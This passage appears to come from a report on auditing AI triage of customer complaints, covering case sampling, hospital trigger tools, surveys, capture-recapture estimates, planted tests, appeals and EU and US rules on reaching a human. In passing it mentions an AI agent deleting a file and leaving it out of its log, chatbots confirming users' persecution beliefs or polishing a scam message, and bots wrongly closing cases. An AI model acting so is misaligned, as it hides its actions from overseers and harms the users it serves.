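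A firm can instead save money by having the second reviewer read all the cases that the first reviewer called serious and a random 200 of the others. Most of the 1,200 cases are plainly harmless, so a second reading of all of them adds little. The random 200 are needed because if the second reviewer sees only the serious cases, nobody will discover what the first reviewer overlooked, and the audit will have its own verification bias. This approach cuts the monthly cost to about $35,000 and still gives the firm some evidence of how often its reviewers miss things.

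## Finding harms that never entered the complaint log

Even if the example desk read every case it closed, it would know about only 2,080 of its 10,000 harmed customers. Under the earlier assumptions, 3,500 of the other 7,920 never noticed the harm, and the rest didn't blame the firm or didn't contact it. Some may have gone to a regulator or a consumer group instead.

The firm needs evidence about these customers that doesn't depend on them getting in touch. It can read its own records, survey customers, compare its cases with another organisation's, or submit test cases with known correct answers.

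### How much harm hospitals' own systems capture

The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) has twice measured how much patient harm hospitals know about. Each time, nurses and physicians searched for harm in the records of a random sample of patients on Medicare, the public insurance for older and disabled people. HHS OIG then asked the hospitals whether their own systems had captured each harm.

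The first study, HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), covered patients who left hospital in October 2008. All 189 hospitals that replied had a reporting system, but staff reported only 40 of 293 harmful events (14 percent), including two of the 18 that killed or permanently disabled a patient. They reported every fall but only one of 17 harms from catheters.

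According to hospital administrators, staff probably did not see 62 percent of all the events as reportable, often because nobody had made an obvious error or because the harm was a known side effect. Another 25 percent were of a kind that staff usually report but had not reported this time. Reporting all of those would have raised the capture rate to only 38 percent. Most of the unreported events were therefore lost at the naming stage, even though the staff were trained professionals.

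HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, published in July 2025, repeated the exercise for patients who left hospital in October 2018. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, the hospitals' systems missed 49 percent of 266 events, and HHS OIG could not tell whether the hospitals had captured another 16 percent. That leaves 94 events, or 35 percent, that they definitely captured, which is fewer than the report's title suggests.

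This is still well above 14 percent. Hospitals had found most of the 94 events by reviewing records or monitoring patients in real time, so the improvement may come more from active searching than from better reporting by staff. The reasons for missing events had hardly changed. Staff did not consider 46 percent of the missed events to be harm, and in another 20 percent they could not distinguish the harm from the patient's underlying disease, according to TechTarget.

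Hospitals were no more likely to capture severe events than temporary ones, so a manager can't assume that the worst harms will come to light by themselves. Even a visible injury can go unreported. Nursing homes failed to report 43 percent of falls that caused major injury and hospitalisation among residents on Medicare, according to the title of a September 2025 report listed on HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* page.

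Hospitals often did not follow up on the events they captured. Of 48 captured events with enough information to judge, hospitals investigated 17 and made improvements after 11. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* also found that federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 events to outside authorities, but hospitals reported only five of those 15.

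### The trigger tool

HHS OIG's reviewers used a version of a method that *IHI Global Trigger Tool for Measuring Adverse Events* (Griffin and Resar, 2009) sets out for ordinary hospitals. A trigger is a clue in a patient's record that something may have gone wrong. Examples include a fall, a sudden drop in haemoglobin, a return to hospital within 30 days, and a dose of vitamin K, which doctors give when a blood thinner has worked too well.

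Every two weeks, the hospital draws ten records at random. Two reviewers, usually nurses, separately scan each record for triggers and closely read only the parts around the triggers they find. They then compare findings, and a physician makes the final decision on whether harm occurred and how bad it was. Reviewers ask, "Would you be happy if the event happened to you?" They ignore whether anyone made a mistake or could have prevented the harm, because the answer would change as medicine improves.

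Each review is limited to 20 minutes because early testers tended to choose thin, easy records, which would have spoiled the random sample. The limit means reviewers will miss some harm in thick records, but the hospital can still track its harm rate over time.

HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals* (2022), which supplied the harms for the 2025 report, shows the method on a larger scale. Nurses screened 834 hospital stays and sent 393 to physicians, who concluded that 25 percent of the 770 patients had been harmed and that 43 percent of the harms were preventable. Physicians never read most of the other 441 stays, so the results could have had the same verification bias that affects cancer scans. HHS OIG reduced this risk by having a second person rescreen the stays that nurses had cleared, and by sending physicians the records of every patient readmitted within 30 days, whatever the nurse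 had found. It still thought reviewers had probably missed some harms.

*Predictive values of trigger tools for identifying adverse events in hospitalized patients* (Gutiérrez-Mendoza, Manias and Nicholson, 2025) reviews 100 studies and puts the tool's average recall at 87 percent and its average precision at 55 percent. These are simple averages from the few studies that reported such figures, and two thirds of the 100 reported none.

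Trigger tools find far more harm than voluntary reports do, but the size of the gap depends on what reviewers count. Pierdevara, Porcel-Gálvez and Eiras (2025), in *Adverse events identified by a trigger tool as indicators of patient safety*, counted 564 harmful events during stays on four Portuguese hospital wards, where staff had voluntarily reported 50. That count included 84 uses of restraints and 81 readmissions, which Griffin and Resar treat as clues to possible harm. Without those, the tool found about eight times as many events as staff reported.

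Language models could make such reviews much faster. *Large Language Models for Drug-Related Adverse Events in Oncology Pharmacy* describes a system that cut the time to review about 9,000 patients' charts from nine weeks to ten minutes. In another comparison, a model detected about 95 percent of adverse events in cancer patients' notes, but only about 15 percent of its flags were correct, so a person would still have to check each one.

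### Reviewing random customer accounts

A firm can look for triggers in its customers' accounts, such as a payment taken twice, a fee that staff later reversed, or a lockout soon after a change of address. Suppose the example desk draws 2,000 of its 500,000 accounts at random, and reviewers find that 40 of those customers suffered harm that month. That is 2 percent of the sample, which gives an estimate of 10,000 customers across all accounts, with a 95 percent interval of about 7,200 to 13,600. At 20 minutes per account, the review would take 667 hours, about a month for four people.

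The firm should adapt the hospital definition of harm before using it. Griffin and Resar exclude psychological harm and harm caused by a lack of needed care, such as a stroke after doctors failed to treat high blood pressure. A triage layer does much of its damage by failing to pass cases on, so reviewers using the hospital definition would ignore many of the cases they most need to find.

Record review also can't detect harm that leaves no trace in the record. An insurance policy may have the right price and a valid signature even though the customer could never have claimed on it. An AI agent may delete a file and leave the deletion out of its log, so reviewers need records that the agent doesn't write, such as a database's own history of changes.

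### OpenAI's use of worsening mood as a trigger

A change in a user's mood during a chat can also trigger a review. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI had AI judges search past ChatGPT conversations for users who became more upset or discouraged. The judges then considered whether ChatGPT had done something wrong that might explain the change, and grouped similar failures. The search covered only users whose settings let OpenAI use their data.

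Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to break OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for model behavior. Some users said exactly what had gone wrong. One had asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete selected data, and ChatGPT, without checking what the user meant or suggesting a backup, wrote one that deleted entire rows. In other conversations, the judges found failures that users did not seem to notice.

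The method can also find harm to someone outside the conversation, but only by luck. In one case, ChatGPT polished a message asking another person for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The judges looked at the conversation only because the user's messages sounded distressed.

Sheahan doesn't estimate how many failures the method misses in live traffic, but the doubled risk suggests that it misses most of them. If mood worsens in 5 percent of conversations, and those are twice as likely as the rest to contain a failure, they contain only about 10 percent of all failures (0.05 × 2 / (0.05 × 2 + 0.95)). The method would miss the other 90 percent. The trigger is therefore useful for discovering new kinds of failure, but not for counting how many occur.

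The complaint log may miss some of the people who most need help. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an AI classifier to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. In some, Claude had told users that their theories of persecution were "CONFIRMED". Severe risks to users' beliefs appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

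In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of distortion got more thumbs-up than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average when users had acted or made judgements against their own values, probably because many of them said they regretted it.

These ratings come only from users who chose to give them, and a user who gives a thumbs-up may not have been happy throughout the chat. Still, an auditor who uses signs of user unhappiness to trigger reviews should also review a random sample of conversations that ended happily.

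### Asking people about their problems

Surveys can reach people who noticed a harm but told nobody who could fix it. The wording matters a great deal, because someone who doesn't think of a problem as legal will answer "no" when asked about legal problems. Researchers who study the public's need for legal help therefore ask about what happened. Aylwin, Gray and Moore report in *Selected Annotated Bibliography of National and Regional Legal Needs Surveys* that these researchers follow Hazel Genn's *Paths to Justice* (1999), which counted any matter that raised a legal issue, whether or not the person recognised it as legal or acted on it.

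About two thirds of the national surveys the OECD examined for its guidance were designed to avoid mentioning law when asking people to identify problems. The interviewer might ask about an injury caused by someone else's mistake, or an argument over money after a divorce. The OECD's model question covers "problems and disputes" in everyday life, and interviewers often hand people cards with examples. Recent surveys of this kind include Canada's in 2021 and Australia's in 2023–24, both covered in the American Bar Foundation's *State of the Art in Civil Legal Needs Surveys* (2025).

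Crime surveys work similarly. Interviewers for the US government's National Crime Victimization Survey describe events, such as an attack or a break-in, and analysts later classify the answers by type of crime. Victims' answers for 2023 imply that the police heard about roughly 45 percent of violent incidents, so a researcher who relied on police records would have missed more than half.

A firm should ask customers about specific events rather than whether they had "cause to complain". It could ask whether any money left their account unexpectedly, whether they were ever unable to get at their money, and whether they gave up on something they were trying to do. For each problem, it should then ask who they thought was responsible, whom they told and what happened. The answers show how many customers dropped out at each stage between noticing a harm and contacting the firm.

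Suppose the example desk surveys 2,000 random customers and 26 describe a harm from that month. That is 1.3 percent of the sample, which gives an estimate of 6,500 across all its customers, with a 95 percent interval of about 4,300 to 9,500.

Small errors can greatly distort an estimate based on such a rare answer. If one in 100 of the unharmed customers wrongly reported a harm, perhaps by misremembering when it happened, the estimate would rise to about 11,400. If everyone answered accurately but harmed customers were twice as likely to reply, it would be about 12,800. With the customer's permission, the firm can check each reported problem against the account. It can also compare people who replied at once with those who replied only after several reminders, for a rough idea of how non-respondents might differ.

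No survey wording will reveal the harm to the 3,500 customers who never noticed it. People who don't know that an AI agent was involved in harming them can't answer questions about the agent, but they can still describe what went wrong.

### Estimating the total from two overlapping lists

Biologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and later catching a second batch. If a tenth of the second batch is marked, the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the fish. This method is called capture-recapture, and a firm can apply it to two lists of complaints.

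Let N be the unknown number of serious problems. The firm escalated n₁ of them, an outside body such as a regulator knows of n₂, and m are on both lists. If the two lists are independent, the firm will have escalated the same share of the outside body's cases as of all cases:

m / n₂ = n₁ / N

Solving for N gives:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

The example desk escalated 1,600 serious cases. The outside body knows of 200 serious cases, and the desk escalated 120 of them, or 60 percent. The estimated total number of serious cases is therefore 1,600 × 200 / 120, or 2,667. The usual 95 percent interval is about 2,370 to 2,940, but it accounts only for chance variation and assumes that the two lists are independent.

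The two lists are rarely independent. Customers with the time, confidence and paperwork to reach a regulator are also likely to get past a chatbot. On the earlier assumptions, 4,160 of the desk's customers blamed the firm for a harm, and people at the firm saw 1,600 of their cases, or 38 percent. If the outside body's 200 complainants were typical of the 4,160, about 77 of them would also be on the firm's list. The actual number is 120, because the same people tend to complain to both. This larger overlap makes the firm's list look more complete than it is and lowers the estimate from 4,160 to 2,667.

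OpenAI's March 2026 monitor shows how misleading this can be. It flagged every agent interaction that employees had reported, so m equals n₂ and the formula gives N = n₁. This implies that the monitor missed nothing, but both lists may contain only the most obvious misbehaviour.

The outside body's rules can also inflate the overlap. As more people follow the CFPB's advice to go to the credit reporting agencies first, more of the CFPB's cases will also be on the agencies' lists, and the estimated total will be smaller.

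Other problems make the estimate too high. If the firm fails to match 20 of the 120 shared cases because customers used a different email address, the estimate rises to 3,200. If escalation usually solves the problem, customers have no reason to go to a regulator, and the overlap shrinks. The two lists may also cover different kinds of harm. Pierdevara and colleagues note that trigger tools and voluntary reports overlap very little. If only five of their hospital's 50 reports had matched the 564 events from the trigger tool, the formula would give a total of 5,640, which would reflect the difference between the methods more than the number of injuries.

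A firm can reduce this last problem by estimating each kind of harm separately. With a third list, perhaps from a consumer charity, analysts can also test whether some pairs of lists overlap more than the other pairs would predict. But adding another list of people who complain will not reveal customers who stay quiet, and someone who never noticed the harm has no chance of appearing on any list.

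The comparison is useful even if nobody trusts the total. The outside body knows of 80 serious cases that the firm didn't escalate, and the firm can look up each one to see whether the AI closed it or the customer never got in touch. The cases the AI closed help explain why the layer missed problems, and the rest show which customers went elsewhere.

### Planting test cases

A mystery shopper poses as a customer and follows a script. The tester decides the right response in advance, so they can see exactly where the organisation fails. Earlier methods start from past harms or complaints, but a planted case like this can test a new chatbot on the day it launches.

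Mystery shoppers know they have a problem and have agreed to pursue it. They may also be more confident than real customers, as the Lending Standards Board's shoppers probably were. They can therefore test what happens once someone makes a claim, but they can't show how many real customers never make one.

Airports test baggage screeners during their normal work. Software adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener flags the bag, a message explains that the threat was a test. If not, the software records a miss and tells the screener. This gives managers a steady measure of the share of dangerous items each screener catches, which real traffic could never provide because real bombs are so rare.

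But an inserted picture tests only whether the screener recognises it, not whether the scanner would have produced a clear image of a real bomb or whether someone could carry one through under their clothes. Undercover testers who walk through the checkpoint can find such gaps. In 2015, news organisations reported that US government testers had got mock explosives or banned weapons past airport security in 67 of 70 attempts.

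A complaint desk needs to test its reviewers by placing invented cases in their queue, and to test the whole route to a person by having mystery shoppers contact the public chatbot or phone line. The shoppers have to follow that route to its end rather than stop when they are offered a transfer.

A firm can also plant harms itself, which is one of the few ways to test how well it detects harms that no customer reports. For example, it might create dummy accounts, charge some of them twice and see whether its own checks detect the double charges.

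These tests cover only the failures their designer imagined. If nobody at the firm knows that a bank's new routing number can stop a benefit payment, nobody will write a test for it. The pass rate also depends on how hard the designer made the cases, so a firm that passes 95 percent of its own tests may do much worse with real customers. The best new tests will probably come from harms found by the other methods, especially those that surprised the people who found them. Social Security could write a test based on the case of the woman whose payments stopped, and run it after every change to its fraud checks.

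### Five estimates of the same month

Planted cases give a pass rate, not a count of real harms. The other methods and the log sample together give the example desk five different figures for the same month.

| Method | Estimate | What it counts | Share of these that a person saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting escalated cases | 1,600 | Serious cases that reviewers read | 100% |
| Sampling closed cases | 2,080 | Serious cases that reached the firm | 77% |
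| Comparing two channels | 2,667 | Serious problems that someone might report, probably too low | 60% |
| Surveying customers | 6,500 | Harms that customers noticed | 25% |
| Reviewing random accounts | 10,000 | Harms that appear in the firm's records | 16% |

The firm could truthfully say that its staff saw 77 percent of serious cases or 16 percent of harms. The 77 percent figure is the right one for judging the AI, because the AI can't escalate a case it never received. The 16 percent figure is better for judging whether customers can rely on the firm to find out when it has harmed them. A firm that publishes either figure should say what it counted.

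Real estimates won't agree this closely. A survey may give a higher total than an account review, either because customers know about harms that the records omit or because they report problems the firm didn't cause. The methods also define harm differently. Reviewers may count a $4 overcharge that no customer would bother to mention and a competent complaint handler would not call serious. Before comparing the totals, the firm should have the same people judge a mix of cases from every method by one standard.

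Combining methods can reveal more. Suppose the desk contacts the 40 customers whose accounts showed harm and asks what they knew before the call. If they are typical, about 26 had noticed the problem, 17 of those blamed the firm, and eight of those 17 got in touch. The firm's log would show that the AI escalated six of the eight. Forty people are too few for precise rates, but the interviews would show that most of the cases that never reached a human had never reached the AI either. The firm would also have to tell 14 people about a harm they had never noticed, and put it right.

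## Appeals, the right to reach a person, and public reporting

Audits help only the few customers whose closed cases a reviewer happens to open. The others need their own way to reach a person, one the AI cannot block. If the same system interprets complaints and controls whether customers can talk to someone, a single weakness can make it both misinterpret a complaint and keep the customer from reaching a person, as happened to Mr H at NatWest.

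### Four routes to a person

A firm can connect customers to a person when they ask, escalate cases automatically when a fixed trigger occurs, keep a separate channel that bypasses the AI, or have staff review a share of closed cases without waiting for a request.

The safest way to let customers request a person is a button that ordinary code handles, because nothing the language model writes can block it. The main drawback is the staff time it takes. Suppose customers pressed it in 5 percent of the contacts that the example desk's AI now closes. Staff would get 4,800 more cases a month in addition to the 4,000 they get now, and reviewing the extra cases at $25 each would cost $120,000. If those cases included half of the 480 serious ones that the AI wrongly closes, recall would rise from 77 to 88 percent.

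A firm can offer a button for reaching a person and still make it useless. The transfer may never happen, as Amy Pollick found with PayPal. Long holds drive people away, and those who stay get little help from an agent who can only repeat the chatbot's answer. The firm should log each request, when a person answered, and whether that person had the authority to fix the problem.

Fixed triggers for escalation help people who wouldn't ask for a human. A firm might escalate whenever a customer has a recorded disability, reports missing money or comes back about the same problem within two weeks. Such triggers create false alarms, since many returning customers only have a small follow-up question. They can also fail if the AI judges whether they have occurred. A California law on food delivery, described by Customer Experience Dive, requires platforms to let customers promptly reach a human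 if automation cannot address their issue, but a bot that wrongly marks the issue as resolved would never set off that trigger. Counting a customer's contacts avoids this problem because the count doesn't depend on the bot's judgement.

A separate channel, such as a staffed phone line or an outside ombudsman, works even when the chatbot is broken, but the firm has to staff it and match its cases with those in the chat log. The channel is useless if the same AI answers the phone or if customers can't find the number. Social media platforms in the EU have to tell users about outside dispute bodies, but Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) says none does so well enough. TikTok told a network of these bodies in August 2025 that it expected to improve its notices by the end of the year. The network asked again in December and got no reply.

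Automatic review is the only one of the four that works for customers who do nothing and whose cases match no trigger. If the desk's staff read a random 5 percent of closed cases, they would do 4,800 reviews, the same number as with the button, but find about 24 misses instead of 240. Some of those 24 customers would never have pressed a button, which is a good reason to have both. Automatic review becomes a formality if staff see only the AI's summary or approve each closure in a few seconds.

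### European law in December 2026

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied to online platforms generally since February 2024, deals most directly with automated handling of complaints. Tan (2026), in *Complaints about online platforms often go nowhere*, explains that machines alone may not decide complaints about a platform's decisions, and that qualified staff must supervise. But a platform might argue that one employee overseeing thousands of automated rejections counts as supervision, even if that employee never reads most of the complaints. Users who still disagree can go to a certified independent body, which must decide within 90 days. Its decision is not binding, although the platform must engage with the process in good faith.

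Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers' interests in Brussels, describes it as a general ban with listed exceptions, such as contractual necessity and explicit consent. Under those two exceptions, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision. The article can cover an automated loan refusal, but it is much less certain to cover a chatbot that files a complaint under the wrong heading, because the firm can say it has not decided anything about the customer.

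The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found in March that the Council, where national governments negotiate, appeared to have dropped that change from its draft. Negotiations were continuing in late May, when delegates were due to discuss a revised text, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026). The current Article 22 applies unless the EU adopts an amendment.

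The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems and obliges their providers to report serious incidents. Its list of high-risk uses includes assessing eligibility for public benefits and triaging emergency patients, but an ordinary complaint desk probably falls outside it. A 2026 amendment delayed the oversight rules until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

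The rules that classify a system as high-risk start on the same dates, so the duty to report serious incidents will probably have little effect before December 2027. Some reports will then go to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, instead of national authorities. These include reports on many high-risk systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. But a provider can only report incidents it knows about, so if its triage layer closes a user's message describing harm, the regulator may never hear of the incident.

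### Rights to a human agent

Spain's Law 10/2025 gives customers a more direct right to reach a person. It allows firms to use AI in customer service, but its preamble says that customers who want personal attention must be able to get it from trained people (BOE, 2025, consolidated text). According to the law firm Garrigues, customers must be able to ask for a person from the main menu at any point. Clifford Chance's *Los servicios de atención al cliente en la normativa de protección* (2026) adds that dissatisfied customers can insist on speaking to a supervisor, and that firms must answer calls within three minutes on average.

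The law covers basic services such as energy and transport, as well as large companies in other sectors. Firms have until 28 December 2026 to comply, according to KPMG (2026), although the preamble mentions a period of six months, which would already have ended. Accredited auditors must check each year that firms' published quality figures are accurate. A firm could still pass with quick answers and poor recall if recall isn't among those figures.

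EU rules may extend a similar right to other countries. Wilson (2026) reported in *EU gives consumers right to talk to human instead of AI chatbot* that shoppers would soon be able to ask for human help. The Connaught Telegraph's *New law gives consumers right to speak to human instead of chatbot* (2026) describes the right as applying to shopping over the phone, so it may be narrower than the headlines suggest.

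The United States has no general federal right to reach a person, since the CFPB never proposed its single-button rule. California's AB 1609, which PYMNTS reports will take effect on 1 January 2027, covers private businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), requires these businesses to let customers ask for a person through "commonly understood commands" during business hours. They must make a good faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes or offer an appointment within one business day. Once an agent has answered, the business should also try to keep any further wait under 15 minutes and the total wait under an hour.

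Several exemptions leave out people who may badly need help. The law does not cover credit reporting agencies, which are the subject of most complaints to the CFPB, or hospitals' communications about care and billing. It also exempts services with a free version and a paid upgrade, which probably include many AI chatbots and social networks. It does not cover government agencies such as Social Security because they are not private businesses. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for an initial violation and $10,000 for each later one, but the law gives customers no right to sue. A firm meets the good faith test by using commercially reasonable standards designed to comply with the law.

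An analysis by the California Assembly argued that "chatbot purgatory" does the most harm to people with urgent problems, such as disputed debts or healthcare. An earlier draft of the bill gave firms five minutes to connect a customer to a person. Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) called that too rigid, and CalChamber's *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots* (2026) warned that the bill's costs could lower the quality of service. The longer limit and the appointment option partly answer these objections, because a firm can spread a sudden rush of requests over the next day, but they are less help to customers with urgent problems, such as a thief emptying their account.

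### Appeals as evidence of wrong decisions

Appeals can reveal little about wrong decisions, although auditing them takes little extra work because someone has already reviewed each case again. Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare, is an example. Its insurers require advance approval for many treatments. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, reports that insurers denied 4.1 million requests in 2024 in full or in part, or 7.7 percent. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 percent of the appealed denials. KFF does not separate denials by AI from denials by staff.

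It would be a mistake to conclude that four in five of all denials were wrong, because nobody reviewed the ones that patients accepted. Let a be the share of denials that people appeal and r the share of appeals that succeed. If every appeal reaches the right answer, the share of wrong denials lies between two limits:

lowest = a × r

highest = a × r + (1 − a)

With 12 percent of denials appealed and 80 percent of those reversed, the share of wrong denials could be as low as 9.6 percent (0.12 × 0.80) if every unappealed denial was correct, or as high as 97.6 percent (9.6 + 88) if every unappealed denial was wrong. For 2024, that means between roughly 380,000 and 4 million denials.

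Even the lower limit is uncertain. KFF notes that an insurer may reverse a denial because the first request lacked required documents. If half the reversals happened for that reason, and the original denials were correct given the documents the insurer had, the lower limit would fall to about 5 percent.

A random sample of unappealed denials would narrow the range far more than additional appeals data. Suppose reviewers read 400 of these denials and judge 25 percent of them wrong. The estimated overall share of wrong denials would be 9.6 + 0.88 × 25, or about 32 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 28 to 35 percent.

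Reversal rates also depend on how appeals work. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 the largest insurers denied 12 percent of standard requests in Medicare Advantage and reversed 67 percent of the denials that people appealed. They reversed 47 percent in Medicaid managed care and 43 percent in the federally run insurance marketplace. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds a denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, which does not happen in the other two markets. HHS OIG has suggested that this gives insurers a reason to look harder at the first appeal. A high reversal rate may partly reflect a better appeals process. The drop from 80.7 to 67 percent is not a clear trend, because the newer figure covers only the largest insurers and standard requests.

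Few appeals can also mean that people find it hard to appeal. At Kaiser, patients and doctors appealed 1.6 percent of denials in 2024, and the insurer reversed 51 percent of those. The reversals show that less than 1 percent of all its denials were wrong, but the true share could be as high as 99 percent because most denials were never appealed. The appeals data would look the same whether Kaiser decides unusually well or its patients are unusually reluctant to appeal.

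### Winning an appeal that changes little

Appeals Centre Europe, one of the independent bodies certified under the Digital Services Act, hears disputes about platforms including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. In the year to March 2026, it received more than 24,000 disputes. It could take about half of them, and it made over 10,200 decisions.

| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
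| Saw the content and overturned the platform | 1,714 | 17% |
| Saw the content and agreed with the platform | 1,193 | 12% |
| Decided for the user by default, because the platform sent no content | 7,378 | 72% |

The Centre overturned 59 percent of the decisions it could properly review. Adding the default decisions would raise the rate to 88 percent, but nobody examined whether the platforms were wrong in those cases, so the share of wrong decisions among all these disputes could be anywhere from 17 to 88 percent. MLex's *Most content-moderation decisions were overturned by EU appeals body, report finds* (2025) gives a rate of more than three quarters for the Centre's first ten months. The lower rate of 59 percent does not show that platforms have improved, because the mix of disputes has changed and the two rates may treat default decisions differently.

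Most of the missing evidence concerns suspended accounts. The Centre accepted more than 5,000 of these disputes but could review the content in fewer than 150. It sided with the user in 35 percent of those. Platforms sometimes said they could not find the post behind the suspension. A user who wins by default may still not get the account back, because the platform can ignore the decision. The Centre sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on harmful posts that three civil society groups had challenged, and it knows of only a handful that platforms carried out. Decisions took 65 days on average, which is a long time for someone who earns a living from an account.

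About 39 percent of the disputes the Centre accepted concerned content that a platform had left up. These disputes most closely resemble a triage layer's misses, because someone had tried to get the platform to act and it had not removed the post. The Centre disagreed with the platform in 63 percent of those it could review. For disputes from digiQ, a Slovak group, the rate was 84 percent. Most of digiQ's cases involved hate speech in Slovak that automated filters had missed or that platforms had not assessed at all. The group chose which posts to challenge, so 84 percent is not an error rate for Slovak posts in general, but it is a good reason to run a paired-text test in Slovak.

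### Who never appeals

Appeals lose people at the same steps as complaints, beginning with naming. As Tan describes, if an AI wrongly tells someone they have no claim, they will walk away, and the system that made the error will get no feedback.

If 12 percent of the example desk's 480 wrongly closed customers appealed and all won, the desk would correct 58 misses, and recall would rise only from 77 to 80 percent. The 7,920 harmed customers who never brought a serious case would have no decision to appeal.

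A firm can reduce these losses by telling customers plainly that an AI closed their case, why, and how to get a person to review it. It can also let a relative or adviser appeal for them. But the customers most likely to give up will still be underrepresented among those who appeal.

### What an operator should publish

Outsiders can judge a triage layer only if they can see how many cases went in, where they ended up, and what people found when they checked them. The table shows what the example desk could publish for one month.

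| Figure | The example desk's entry | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts | 100,000 | The scale of the system |
| Escalations | 4,000, of which 1,600 serious | Precision and the reviewers' workload |
| Closures and abandonments | 96,000 together, split unknown | Whether the firm counts people who gave up as successes |
| Audit sample | 1,200 closed cases, 6 serious | Recall, here between 60 and 90 percent |
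| Recall by group | Yearly, because six serious cases are too few to divide | Whose problems the layer misses |
| Threshold changes | Date, direction and effect on escalations | Whether fewer alerts mean fewer problems |
| Requests for a person | Number made, number connected and waiting time | Whether the route to a person works |
| Appeals | Number received, upheld and carried out | Whether winning changes anything |

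Counts matter because percentages alone can make similar organisations look very different. In 2024, Elevance and UnitedHealth each denied about 13 Medicare Advantage requests per 100 members. But Elevance's denial rate was 4.2 percent and UnitedHealth's was 12.8 percent, because Elevance handled 3.0 requests per member and UnitedHealth handled 1.0. Federal rules now require insurers to publish percentages but leave the counts optional. Without counts, readers can't tell whether an insurer that reports reversing 0 percent of denials on appeal rejected every appeal or received none.

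The Meta and OpenAI figures discussed earlier cover only small parts of this list. Meta reports accuracy percentages without counts, and OpenAI reports the number of police referrals without a total. OpenAI's account of its coding-agent monitor is closer to what outsiders need because it gives both the approximate number of records and the number of alerts.

### The case against disclosure

Publishing a threshold can help people evade it. A fraudster who knows that the AI escalates transfers above $900 will send $890. A firm can avoid this by showing the exact rule only to an auditor and publishing when the threshold changed and how that affected escalations. Firms can game published figures too. The easiest way to raise recall is to define "serious" more narrowly, so an outsider should judge some of the sampled cases each year.

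Detailed figures can also expose people. If a firm reports two serious cases among deaf customers in a small town, neighbours may guess who those customers are. Merging small groups and withholding low counts deals with most of this risk. To report recall by group, the firm must also know who belongs to each group, which is a harder problem because many customers would rather not tell their bank their ethnicity or state of health. The firm can ask customers to volunteer this information, though those who do may not be typical, or it can publish the results of paired-text tests instead.

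Cost is a serious objection. The cheaper version of the example desk's audit costs $35,000 a month, or 35 cents per contact, which is half the 70 cents that the CFPB's source expected a chatbot to save on each interaction. Auditing once a quarter would cut this to about 12 cents, but the firm might then take months to notice a fault. A small business with 2,000 contacts a month could hardly read 1,200 of them. The law could exempt such firms, or a supplier whose chatbot many of them use could run one audit across all its clients.

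Firms also have a commercial reason to disclose little. One that admits to a recall of 77 percent will look worse than a competitor that advertises 97 percent accuracy, even if the competitor's layer misses more. Voluntary reporting therefore puts firms that measure their misses honestly at a disadvantage, unless a regulator requires the same figures from everyone. The format has to be compulsory too. The federal government offered insurers an optional template for their reports, but KFF found that most used different formats, which made their figures hard to compare.
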